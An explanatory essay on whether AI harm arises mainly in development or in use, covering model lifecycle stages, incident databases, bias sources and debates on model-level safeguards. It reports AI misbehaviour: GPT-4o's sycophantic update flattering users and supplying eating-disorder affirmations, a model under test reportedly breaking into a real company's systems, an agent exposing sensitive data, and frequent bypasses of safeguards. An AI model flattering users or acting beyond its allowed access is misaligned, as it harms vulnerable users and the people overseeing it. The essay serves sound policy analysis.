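# Harms from the widespread use of AI compared with risks from its development

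## What counts as development, deployment and harm

The harms of artificial intelligence (AI) range from machine-written scam emails to job applications that a faulty model rejected. A common view is that most harm arises when people use AI, and comparatively little while a company is still training a model. Whether this is right affects where governments and companies should direct their effort. If harm comes from use, inspectors should look at the employer, hospital or social network that runs a system, and rules can wait until a product reaches customers. If some harm starts earlier, such rules would take effect after that harm has begun, and companies should test a model before even their own staff use it.

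Models cross several boundaries between training and use, some of them repeatedly, so there is more than one answer to where a harm arises. Whether it counts as a harm of development or of deployment depends largely on how those terms are defined.

### The stages of a model's life

Most of the current debate concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing images. The most capable of these at a given time are called frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how companies make such models in stages that often overlap.

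Development starts with developers and hired data workers collecting a huge number of examples from across the internet, then cleaning, labeling and filtering them. Filters can remove duplicates, private information or text that contains dangerous knowledge, so developers make decisions that affect safety before any model exists.

Pre-training comes next. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During pre-training, software runs billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result of pre-training is a base model, which has picked up a lot of information but does not yet behave like an assistant.

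Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant or into an agent, which carries out long tasks with tools and little supervision. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring process rates them, and the software adjusts the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The scores can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from automatic checks of the answer.

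Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation until the results satisfy them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes the model's abilities and the safety tests it went through. Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model saved at various points in training, including a version without any safeguards, and gave outside groups, including government bodies, access to run their own tests. However, performance before deployment does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap.

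Before most people can use a model, someone has to build it into a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters on inputs and outputs. Two products that use the same model can therefore differ a good deal in how dangerous they are.

Development covers everything a company does to make a model before others can use it. Deployment means putting the model to work on real tasks, and it often begins inside the company. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model for real work, whether or not outsiders ever get access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, expects companies to use their most advanced systems internally first. The reasoning is mainly economic. Researchers' labour is the scarcest and most valuable in an AI company,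 so a model that can do part of their job gives the company a lead and a reason to show competitors as little as possible. The study also argues that internal use could be riskier than anything on public sale.

Release means making a model available to people outside the company, through a product, a paid interface or downloadable weights. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally before releasing it. Early signs in training had suggested very strong abilities, so Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's own infrastructure. It then opened an early version to internal use on 24 February 2026. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploited them without human help. On 7 April, after six weeks of internal use, Anthropic announced that it would not offer the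 model to the general public but would provide it to a small number of partners that maintain important software infrastructure, for cybersecurity work only.

Anthropic then released a model of this class for general use in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It judged that new guardrails made a version named Claude Fable 5 safe enough for everyone, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted users. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, similarly limits unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking abilities to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. The current versions of Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Whether Anthropic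 has "released the model" therefore depends on which safeguards come with it and who is asking for access.

Publishing a model's weights is the fullest form of release. Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where no one monitors them. A company that keeps its weights and sells access can still change the product or withdraw it. If nobody used the published weights for a real task, the model would be released without being deployed, the reverse of Mythos Preview's first six weeks, when it was deployed without being released.

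Adoption comes next, when firms and individuals start using a system in their daily work and lives. Bengio and colleagues report that almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026. Many organisations deploy models they had no part in training. A retailer's customer-service chatbot, for example, may run on another company's model. During adoption, developers monitor how a product performs, collect user feedback and fine-tune the model again, so a popular model is usually in use and under development at the same time.

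### Harm and risk

A harm is damage that has happened. A risk is the chance of damage, weighted by its size. In the simplest form, if an event has probability p and would cause a loss L, then

risk = p × L

A hypothetical accident with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing 10,000 people has the same expected death toll as a harm certain to kill ten. A register of past incidents would include the ten deaths, but it would include the accident only if it had happened.

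The claim that most AI *harm* arises in use differs from the claim that most AI *risk* does. Incident records, court cases and surveys can support the claim about harm, but the claim about risk also needs forecasts, which have weaker evidence behind them. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as solid for harms from AI-generated media or for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but dependent on modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that more capable systems might bring. Having seen little harm from training does not show that training is safe, because that is a claim about risk.

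Even a harm that has already happened can be hard to date. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) separates an "initial harm", roughly an event that would by default leave someone worse off or violate their rights, from its later impact. The words "by default" allow for the harm to be remedied afterwards. If a worker loses her job to AI and then receives compensation worth more than her wages, she has still suffered an initial harm, though its eventual impact on her finances is positive. Anyone counting harms has to decide whether to count initial harms or eventual impacts.

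A definition of harm also needs a baseline. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing models or other technology. A chatbot that drafts a fraudulent email adds little risk if ready-made templates are easy to find online. By this measure, publishing the same weights might be dangerous one year and nearly harmless the next, once equally capable models are widely available.

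### Three answers to "where does it arise?"

People who ask where a harm arises may mean the stage at which something caused it (its origin), the stage at which people suffer it (its occurrence), or the stage at which someone could best stop it (its point of prevention). These stages tend to coincide in ordinary accidents, so few people separate them, but with AI they are often months apart and in different organisations.

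Bernardi and colleagues describe a causal chain that helps distinguish development, deployment and harm. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could do damage, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to further impact. In their running example, a criminal has a general-purpose model write spear-phishing messages, which are emails tailored to trick particular employees, in order to break into an arms manufacturer. The initial harm is the break-in, and the further impact might come when a foreign state buys the stolen designs and builds a weapon from them.

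Each link offers a place to intervene:

- The developer can train the model to refuse such requests.
- It can sell access through a monitored interface instead of publishing the weights.
- The manufacturer can make its employees' names and contact details harder to find.
- It can teach staff to recognise phishing, and restrict who may open sensitive files.
- It can plant false documents among the real ones, so that a thief gains less.

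This harm comes from misuse, which means a person's use of a model to harm someone else, and it both originates and occurs in deployment. The best stage at which to prevent it may still be a different one, because that depends on the cost of each measure and how well it works. Training the model to refuse such requests during post-training might protect thousands of firms at once, or it might fail as soon as someone rephrases the request.

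The claim that "most AI harm arises in use" is close to a truism if it means that most harm occurs during use, because a model usually has to be run before it can harm anyone. There are exceptions, such as damage to the people whose data or labour goes into a model, or harm from a model that reaches outside systems during testing, but they are not easy to find. If the claim means that most harm originates in use, it is empirical and might be false. If it means that harm is best prevented at the point of use, it is policy advice, and evidence about when people got hurt does not establish it.

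This ambiguity also affects data on AI risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository* collects more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and classifies the timing of each as pre-deployment, post-deployment or other. If a developer introduces a flaw in training and it harms a customer a year later, whoever classifies the risk must choose between when the flaw was introduced and when the harm occurred, because the scheme allows only one timing per risk. The totals for each category therefore cannot show whether deployment causes most of the harm or is only when the harm appears.

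### Seven sources of harm

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives a more detailed account of where harms originate. Suresh and Guttag were responding to the habit of blaming every failure on "biased data", and they wanted terms that identify the step where a problem entered. The 2021 version of the paper lists seven sources of harm.

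| Source of harm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data are accurate, but they record a world with harmful patterns | Language models tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men |
| Representation bias | The data contain too little about some of the people or places the model will serve | About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection, come from the United States and 1% from China |
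| Measurement bias | The recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the thing that matters | Arrests stand in for crime |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups for whom the same signal means different things | General tools mistake a local rapper's lyrics for aggression in Chicago teenagers' tweets |
| Learning bias | A technical choice in training widens gaps in accuracy | Compressing a model costs the most accuracy on rare kinds of data |
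| Evaluation bias | The test data do not resemble the people the model will serve | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two face-recognition benchmarks, so testers missed failures on their faces |
| Deployment bias | People use the model for a problem other than the one it is meant to solve | Courts use crime-prediction scores to help set sentences |

Six of the seven kinds of cause on Suresh and Guttag's list enter before deployment, which fits poorly with the claim that harm comes from use. But the count is weak evidence, because a single kind could account for most of the victims, and Suresh and Guttag add that the categories overlap. They also wrote with models in mind that support one decision, such as whether to grant a loan. A general-purpose chatbot has no single intended problem, so it is much harder to say when people are using it for something it wasn't meant to do.

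Deployment bias is the source that best fits the claim, and criminal sentencing is an example. Risk-assessment tools estimate how likely a person is to commit a future crime, and judges and parole officers may consult them when deciding on release before trial. Some courts have also used them to help determine the length of a sentence, which Suresh and Guttag call "off-label" use. The probability that someone will reoffend does not measure what they deserve for a past act. The legal scholar Erin Collins, whose work Suresh and Guttag cite, describes how such use can justify more imprisonment based on personal characteristics.

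Suresh and Guttag write the process as a chain of functions. A model has learned a function f that turns facts about a defendant, x, into a score. People and institutions then turn the score, together with other information z, into a decision d:

d = h(f(x), z)

The function h represents how the number is used, which depends on the judge, the court's rules and the screen layout. A developer's tests measure the forecast f, not the outcome d that affects the defendant. Making f more accurate would not solve the sentencing problem, because even a perfect forecast of reoffending would be the wrong quantity to use. Suresh and Guttag cite a study of such tools in Kentucky, where evaluating the system in isolation had led to unrealistic ideas about its benefits and consequences.

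This harm both originates and occurs in deployment. Courts could prevent it by refusing to use the scores for sentencing, but Suresh and Guttag also suggest interpretable models and interfaces that show uncertainty, which a developer has to build beforehand. The same tools also have a flaw that arises before deployment. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, so arrests are a distorted measure of crime, and one such tool, COMPAS, wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. A defendant whose sentence is based on that score may suffer from both measurement bias and deployment bias, and there is no way to determine how many of the extra months are due to each.

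### A hiring model and a set of stolen weights

Suresh and Guttag open their paper with two imaginary colleagues at a hospital. One trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She retrains it with additional records of women who had heart attacks, and it improves. The other trains a model to predict from a CV who would make a good laboratory technician, using past candidates and the ratings that people gave them. His model gives women lower scores, and collecting many more examples of women doesn't change this.

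The ratings themselves were unfair, so a larger sample would only train the model on more examples of the same prejudice. Fixing this would require replacing the ratings as the training label, for instance with a more careful measure of how well people did the job.

Women suffer the damage only when an employer runs the model on real applications, so it occurs in deployment. Its origin lies in development, in the choice of human ratings as the thing to predict. One could push it back further, to the raters, whose prejudice was there before anyone thought of a model; but then the model still has to answer for carrying their judgement over to applicants they never met. The best point of prevention is also in development, where changing the label removes the cause. An employer could compare how the model scores men and women and decline to use it, which would spare the applicants without giving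 the hospital a working tool. (This is an allocative harm, one that withholds a job or a resource. Suresh and Guttag distinguish it from representational harm, such as stereotyping, which is harder to measure and so easier to leave out of a count.)

Stolen weights are a different kind of exception. Suppose thieves copy a frontier model from its developer's servers after training but before anyone has put it to use. They remove the safeguards, which Bernardi and colleagues note can be cheap for a small team with access to the weights, and use the model to attack a power company. The harm comes from real use, so it occurs in deployment by any reasonable definition, yet the developer has not deployed or released the model. A rule that takes effect when a company brings a product to market would not have applied to the developer.

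The blackout originated partly in the thieves' misuse and partly in the weak security that let them in, which was a development failure. Prevention belongs more clearly to development, because stolen weights, like published ones, cannot be recovered. Protecting the weights while they are still on the developer's own machines is the last step at which one organisation can stop every later misuse of them. After that, each potential victim has to defend itself. A milder case has already occurred. Meta made its Llama model available to researchers on request, and within a week the weights had leaked onto the open internet. Nobody had to break in, but the leak in effect turned a limited release into a general one without Meta's consent.

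### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest real case is OpenAI's update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in late April 2025. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts.

The cause was a change in post-training. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, each with a fresh round of training. In the reinforcement-learning step, the company scores responses on several signals together, among them whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Put simply, training pushes up a sum of the form

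R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

in which each r is a response's score on one signal and each w is the importance that signal gets. Only the proportions matter, so adding a term dilutes all the others even if no one touches them. The April update added a term based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It looked sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. A shorter post from a few days before, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had put it down to too much focus on short-term feedback.

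OpenAI did test the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users given the new version with those of other users, and the users with the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted this result too much, because the A/B test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions that the new signal had trained the model to improve. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for direct harm by a malicious user, but a flattering chatbot can cause harm without one. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable test results and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong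 call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

How much harm this did is uncertain, and OpenAI's accounts include no estimate of how many people were harmed in those few days. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI conceded that sycophantic conversations can cause distress. In one exchange, which Bloomberg reported and the article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retold, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. The exchange is good evidence of a risk, since it suggests what someone who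 was really ill might have received.

Any harm occurred after release, in private conversations with a finished product, but it originated in development, in the choice of reward signals. But the feedback behind the new signal came from people who were already using ChatGPT, so use had shaped the training that shaped the next round of use. A timeline with a single line between development and deployment doesn't represent this loop well.

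OpenAI could have prevented the problem at several points, most easily before launch, when testing for sycophancy or taking the testers' unease seriously would have been enough. Most of its reforms therefore apply before launch. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B test results are good. It also said that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. In line with this, it plans an opt-in "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model early. Like the A/B test, this phase would be both a test and a small release.

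The damage was limited to a few days because OpenAI held the weights and could replace the model on its own servers. If it had published the April version for download, it could still have released a corrected model, but anyone who preferred the flattering one could have kept using it.

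## What counts of recorded harms show

Two tallies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) bear on the claim that AI does most of its harm in use. In the first, which counts risks that experts have described, 13% of the risks arise before deployment and 62% after it. In the second, which counts reported incidents, only 2% arise before deployment. Neither tally measures how much harm anyone suffered, so both are weaker evidence for the claim than they seem.

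### Risks named in published lists

For the first tally, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, looked for published lists that sort the risks of AI in general, leaving out those about a single industry or product. Their searches found 17,288 articles. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that used their earlier choices to select which articles to show them next, and 43 documents qualified. They added another 31 from experts' recommendations up to December 2025.

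The team copied 1,725 risks from these 74 documents, keeping the original wording. A single reviewer then tried to code each risk by who or what causes it, whether the outcome is intended, and when it occurs, and succeeded for 1,480 of them. While 13% of risks occur before deployment and 62% after it, the other 25% either span both phases, as the electricity use of generative models does, or have no stated time. The most common combination, at 18% of all risks, was a person deliberately causing harm with a system already in use.

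Slattery and colleagues counted a product as deployed once end users, and not only its developers, were using it. By that definition, a model that a company's own engineers use for real work may still count as "pre-deployment", so the 13% could include some risks of internal deployment.

The larger problem is that the percentages measure how often authors mention a kind of risk. A risk that appears in ten lists counts ten times, whether it is trivial or catastrophic, and a risk that nobody has thought of isn't counted. The 62% is therefore good evidence of where experts have looked, but only weak evidence of where harm arises. Slattery and colleagues didn't record likelihood or severity, and they write that the right balance between the two phases would depend on evidence about how likely and how severe the risks are. They also worry that so much attention to deployed systems could hide dangers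 that come from development itself.

### Incidents that people have reported

The second tally, the AI Incident Database, counts events reported to have happened. Sean McGregor began work on it in 2018, modeling it on aviation accident records. Its editors collect public reports, mostly news stories, and combine those about the same event into one entry. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI, but they do not investigate whether each allegation is true.

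MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort these entries by the same categories of cause and timing as the repository. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that it has sorted 1,600 of them. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original design, in which the model first summarises the reports on an incident, lists the harms and assigns the categories. In a separate step, it rates the severity of each harm without seeing the articles' commentary, because the commentary had led to errors.

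The newest version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's classification places 2% of incidents before deployment and almost all the rest after it. The share before deployment was no more than a few percent in any year. An older, smaller set on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page contains 988 incidents, of which 958 were post-deployment, 22 were pre-deployment and 8 were neither.

The model's mistakes probably don't explain the split of 98 to 2. In a trial for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts classified ten incidents separately and then agreed on final answers. All eight language models tested matched those answers on cause and timing more often than the experts had initially matched each other. Ten incidents is a tiny sample, but an error rate large enough to overturn the split would probably have been noticeable.

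About half of all incidents in the tracker are intentional, and malicious use is the largest category. In an earlier version, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, malicious use made up 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. Of the 426 malicious incidents, 329 fell into the subcategory of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which made up about 27% of all incidents. Very few malicious incidents were cyberattacks.

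Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) in *TIME*. Since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video (realistic fake footage) have outnumbered those linked to self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Daniel Atherton, an editor of the database, told Booth that the overall rise in incidents partly reflects closer media attention. The eightfold growth in reports is therefore not a reliable measure of how much malicious use has increased.

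Of the recorded harms, fraud nevertheless best supports the claim. When someone uses AI to imitate a daughter's voice and extort money from her father, the harm both originates and occurs in that use. A developer might have made the imitation harder, but nobody was harmed until a criminal used the tool.

### What the incident record leaves out

The 2% figure is partly a result of the database's inclusion rules. The AI Incident Database indexes harms from "the deployment of artificial intelligence systems", and its editors normally exclude model errors confined to testing. They also exclude stories in which AI is only the destination for someone's data, so many complaints about how companies gather training material are left out. One exception, listed on the database's *Claude* page, is a July 2026 case in which a model under test reportedly broke into a real company's systems. The database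 combines 16 reports of this case into one entry.

Other collectors define AI harm differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers news about AI. Its definition, given in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of AI. In September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,600 events, eleven times as many as the MIT tracker, but its total includes hazards that had not yet hurt anyone.

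Even for incidents that qualify, the timing category does not distinguish the stage where a harm originates from the stage where it occurs. It is defined as the stage at which a risk *occurs*, but the June 2026 update describes the causal categories as recording the stage a harm *stems from*. A coder who goes by occurrence will file a wrongful arrest after a false facial-recognition match under deployment, even if the match was wrong because the training images lacked similar faces.

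Coding the incidents by origin instead could change the result a lot. Among the 988 incidents with raw counts, 253 involved a system that was not capable or robust enough for its task and 115 involved unfair discrimination or misrepresentation. Together they make up 37% of the set, and both kinds of failure can start with data or training. If half of them did, coding by origin would raise the pre-deployment share from 2% to about 20%. The half is a guess for illustration. Finding the real figure would require tracing the cause of each case, and news stories rarely contain enough technical detail for that.

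Diffuse harms are also missing, because an incident needs a specific event. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to treat a study that finds only an overall pattern as an "issue", which is not counted. Suppose a thousand firms each hire one fewer trainee because AI now does some of the work. A thousand people are without a job they would otherwise have had, but there is no event to report, because none of them was dismissed and none can know that AI was the reason.

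The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, for example, records no more than three incidents of socioeconomic and environmental harm in any year. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that were added to the database between May and July 2026, and only five of them concern jobs, prices or the profiling of applicants. These five are disputes over particular practices, such as an AI-assisted round of layoffs at Meta. Simon Mylius, who built the tracker's original classifier, told Booth that losses of privacy and rights are also less obvious in any single incident but "add up to quite significant harms overall". Most of these missing harms come from the use of AI, so including them would strengthen the claim.

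The counts also miss events inside companies, and including those could weaken the conclusion drawn from them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames legal liability. Companies know most about their own failures, but a plaintiff's lawyer would want any frank written account of what went wrong. He had hoped that companies and governments would share incident data, but after eight years they largely haven't. European and Californian rules require reports only of the most serious cases. Some internal events do become public, but that depends on somebody telling a journalist. One of the 148 new entries concerns an AI agent at Meta whose advice reportedly exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't supposed to see it.

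The editors' interests also affect the numbers. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around its election and worked backwards through the local press. He warns that clusters like this do not measure how often harm occurs. If an editor searched for accidents in AI laboratories in the same way, the pre-deployment share might rise even if those accidents had not become more common.

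### From the number of incidents to the amount of harm

Even a complete count of incidents would not show where most of the harm arises, because it would give equal weight to incidents of very different sizes. One entry in Atherton's roundup concerns a name-reading system that skipped graduates at an Arizona college ceremony. Another concerns Google's earthquake alerts, which reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people before the 2023 earthquake in Turkey.

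An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a register contains 100 incidents. Of these, 98 happened after deployment and each did one unit of harm, while two happened before deployment and each did 100 units. The pre-deployment share of total harm is then

(2 × 100) / (2 × 100 + 98 × 1) = 200 / 298 ≈ 67%

So 2% of the incidents did two thirds of the harm. The result depends entirely on how much larger the average pre-deployment incident is:

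| Average size of a pre-deployment incident, compared with one after deployment | Pre-deployment share of total harm |
|---|---|
| The same | 2% |
| 10 times as large | 17% |
| 49 times as large | 50% |
| 100 times as large | 67% |

The conclusion that most harm arises after deployment therefore depends on the assumption that pre-deployment incidents are, on average, less than 49 times as harmful as post-deployment ones. That assumption may well be true. The factor of 100 in the example is made up, so the example is not evidence that accidents in development are worse than accidents in use.

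Gaps in reporting have the same effect as differences in size, and the two multiply. If pre-deployment incidents were ten times as large and a tenth as likely to reach the register, their share of the harm would again be 67%. But many scam victims tell nobody, or never learn that AI was involved. If these cases go unrecorded most often, the true pre-deployment share could be below 2%.

The tracker also rates severity, but these ratings are much less reliable than the ones for timing. When the two experts in the pilot study rated severity independently, their agreement was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mylius's earlier spot checks suggested that about a fifth of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. He also doesn't claim that a given score means the same amount of harm in different categories,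 so a "4" for financial loss and a "4" for loss of privacy can't simply be added together, and the scores can't be used to calculate shares of total harm.

### Risks too rare to show up in a count

By most accounts, the largest dangers people fear from AI have not happened yet, so no count of past events includes them.

Take a hypothetical disaster that would kill 100,000 people and has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. The chance of getting through ten years without it is

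0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%

Suppose a disaster that would kill 100,000 people has a 1% chance of happening each year. That risk averages 1,000 deaths a year, yet a decade without the disaster is about 90% likely. If the yearly chance were one in a million, the average would be one death every ten years, and a clean decade would be almost certain. The two risks differ by a factor of 10,000, but a clean decade is only about 1.1 times as likely under the second as under the first. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should hardly change their mind after ten clean years.

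Ten years without a catastrophe are evidence against very high probabilities. If the yearly chance were 26% or more, there would be at most a 5% chance of going a decade without one. This assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which is doubtful when the models keep changing. Experience with weaker systems might be a poor guide to the risk from a model that can find and exploit software flaws without help.

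No catastrophe from AI development has been recorded, but that is consistent with a 1% chance of one, a one-in-a-million chance or no chance at all. The record therefore gives no more support to people who expect a catastrophe than to people who dismiss the idea. The case for a large risk has to rest on other evidence, such as how models behave in tests and whether a plausible chain of events leads from that behavior to a disaster.

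Near misses could help, because they are more common than disasters and show which safeguards fail. The AI Incident Database accepts some of them, but Atherton and McGregor would usually leave out a case where a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down, because the built-in safeguard worked. That makes sense for a register of harm, but an engineer estimating the chance of a serious accident would want to know how often the robot had to stop itself.

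## The argument that danger lies in use rather than in the model

Counting past incidents cannot show where someone could best prevent the next one. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a case for concentrating on use that needs no count. The two Princeton computer scientists object to an assumption behind much safety work, which is that a developer can test a model, correct its faults and then know that it is safe. Their argument has four steps:

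1. The same output can be harmless or harmful, depending on the context.
2. The model usually lacks the information that would show which it is.
3. So nobody can settle whether a model is safe by looking at the model alone.
4. So the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, where people use what it produces.

If the argument is correct, governments and companies have reason to focus their defences on how AI is used. The argument doesn't show that development causes little harm, because a harm can originate in development and still be easiest to stop at the point of use.

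### What a model knows about a phishing email

Suppose a criminal wants an office worker to open an infected file. He asks a model for a polite email reminding her that a project is due on Friday and asking her to look at the attachment. An honest project manager might send the same words. The danger is in the attachment, which the criminal adds later and the model never receives. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails.

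In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people ask a model for such an email, and ten of them are criminals. If the model can't tell them apart, it must either help the ten criminals or turn away 9,990 honest users. Even a good filter, which catches nine of the ten criminals and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else, would flag about 109 people, of whom about 100 would be honest.

Email scanners and lists of known malicious websites do better because they can examine the file or link that does the damage. They also work when a person wrote the email.

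Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They argue that information on how to create pathogens is already online, and that the harder steps are getting the materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask are ordinary questions about biology. To spread disinformation, a propagandist could ask a truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and then add the misleading context himself.

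The essay's title is broader than its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they are mainly concerned with misuse, which for them includes students cheating on homework. They think the argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents, and they set aside people's overreliance on flawed legal or medical advice, where they agree that studying the model makes sense. They allow exceptions even within misuse. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so a model should refuse to produce it, and they take a similar view of copyrighted text that a model reproduces from memory. They also think safety training has some use.

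### When refusing is worth the cost

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) accepts several of these points but rejects the slogan. He argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or the setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

A little arithmetic supports him. A developer doesn't need to know whether a particular request is malicious in order to decide how the model should treat requests of that kind. Refusing them is worthwhile if

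p × H > (1 − p) × B

where p is the chance that a request is malicious, H is the harm that a refusal prevents when it is, and B is the benefit that an honest user loses. Take the email first, and suppose that one request in 1,000 is malicious, that a refusal then prevents $200 of damage, and that an honest email is worth $1. The left side comes to 20 cents and the right side to almost a dollar, so the model should write the email.

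Now suppose someone asks for detailed help with making a pathogen more contagious. Perhaps only one such request in 100,000 is malicious, but refusing that one prevents an average of $1 billion in damage, while refusing an honest researcher deprives them of $1,000 worth of help. The left side is $10,000 and the right side about $1,000, so the model should refuse. These figures are also made up, but the model has equally little information about the user in both cases, so that lack of information doesn't settle what it should do.

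Narayanan and Kapoor came close to this reasoning in a correction. They had first listed nonconsensual sexual images as another exception, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the subject consented. They agreed, but added that refusing to generate any nude images is still a worthwhile trade-off for many developers, whereas refusing to write any emails is not. Refusing a narrow set of questions about pathogens could also be worthwhile. Their first step therefore holds for most requests, but it doesn't rule out useful safeguards in the model.

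### Marginal risk

The most likely reply is that H is small for pathogens, because a terrorist could find the same information elsewhere. This is a claim about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Estimates of marginal risk have to account for existing defences as well as existing tools. A model's refusal prevents nothing if a library book contains the same information, but a book is no substitute for a model that can work out which step of the terrorist's experiment went wrong.

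Narayanan and Kapoor helped write a framework for judging the release of open models by their marginal risk. It rated that risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, but as substantial for sexual images made without consent. The rating for software flaws dates from 2024, long before models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, and a low marginal risk for one generation of models is weak evidence that the risk will be low for the next.

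The choice of baseline also matters. If each of ten successive models raises some risk by 10% over the model before it, every release looks tolerable compared with the last, but by the tenth the risk is about 2.6 times what it was at the start. A developer who compares a new model only with competitors' current models will miss this cumulative increase, so someone also needs to compare the risk with its level at a fixed date.

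### Safety in context and failures that cross contexts

Safety engineers have long agreed that nobody can judge a component's safety entirely in isolation. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call the traditional approach "downstream" safety because it examines a system where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on how hard it can press against a frail resident. In a factory, the main danger may be to maintenance staff, who need to be able to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach. Even with an electric car motor, one of the three researchers found it harder to analyse every possible arrangement of motors and wheels than one actual car.

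McDermid and colleagues use "upstream" safety to mean the tests that frontier developers run on a model's general abilities, largely without a particular use in mind. In some tests, tens of percent of attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeed. That rate looks terrible to engineers whose targets can be one dangerous failure in a million hours, but McDermid and colleagues note that whether it is acceptable depends on what the model is used for.

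So far this supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But McDermid and colleagues also describe dangers that a purely downstream approach would miss. They compare the theft of a model's weights to a jet engine that bursts and cuts the aircraft's power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once, because the consequences reach far beyond the part that failed. They also ask what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport failed in the same way at the same time. A shipping regulator that checks how ships use AI could still lack both the authority and the staff to deal with a fault in a model that railways and airlines also use.

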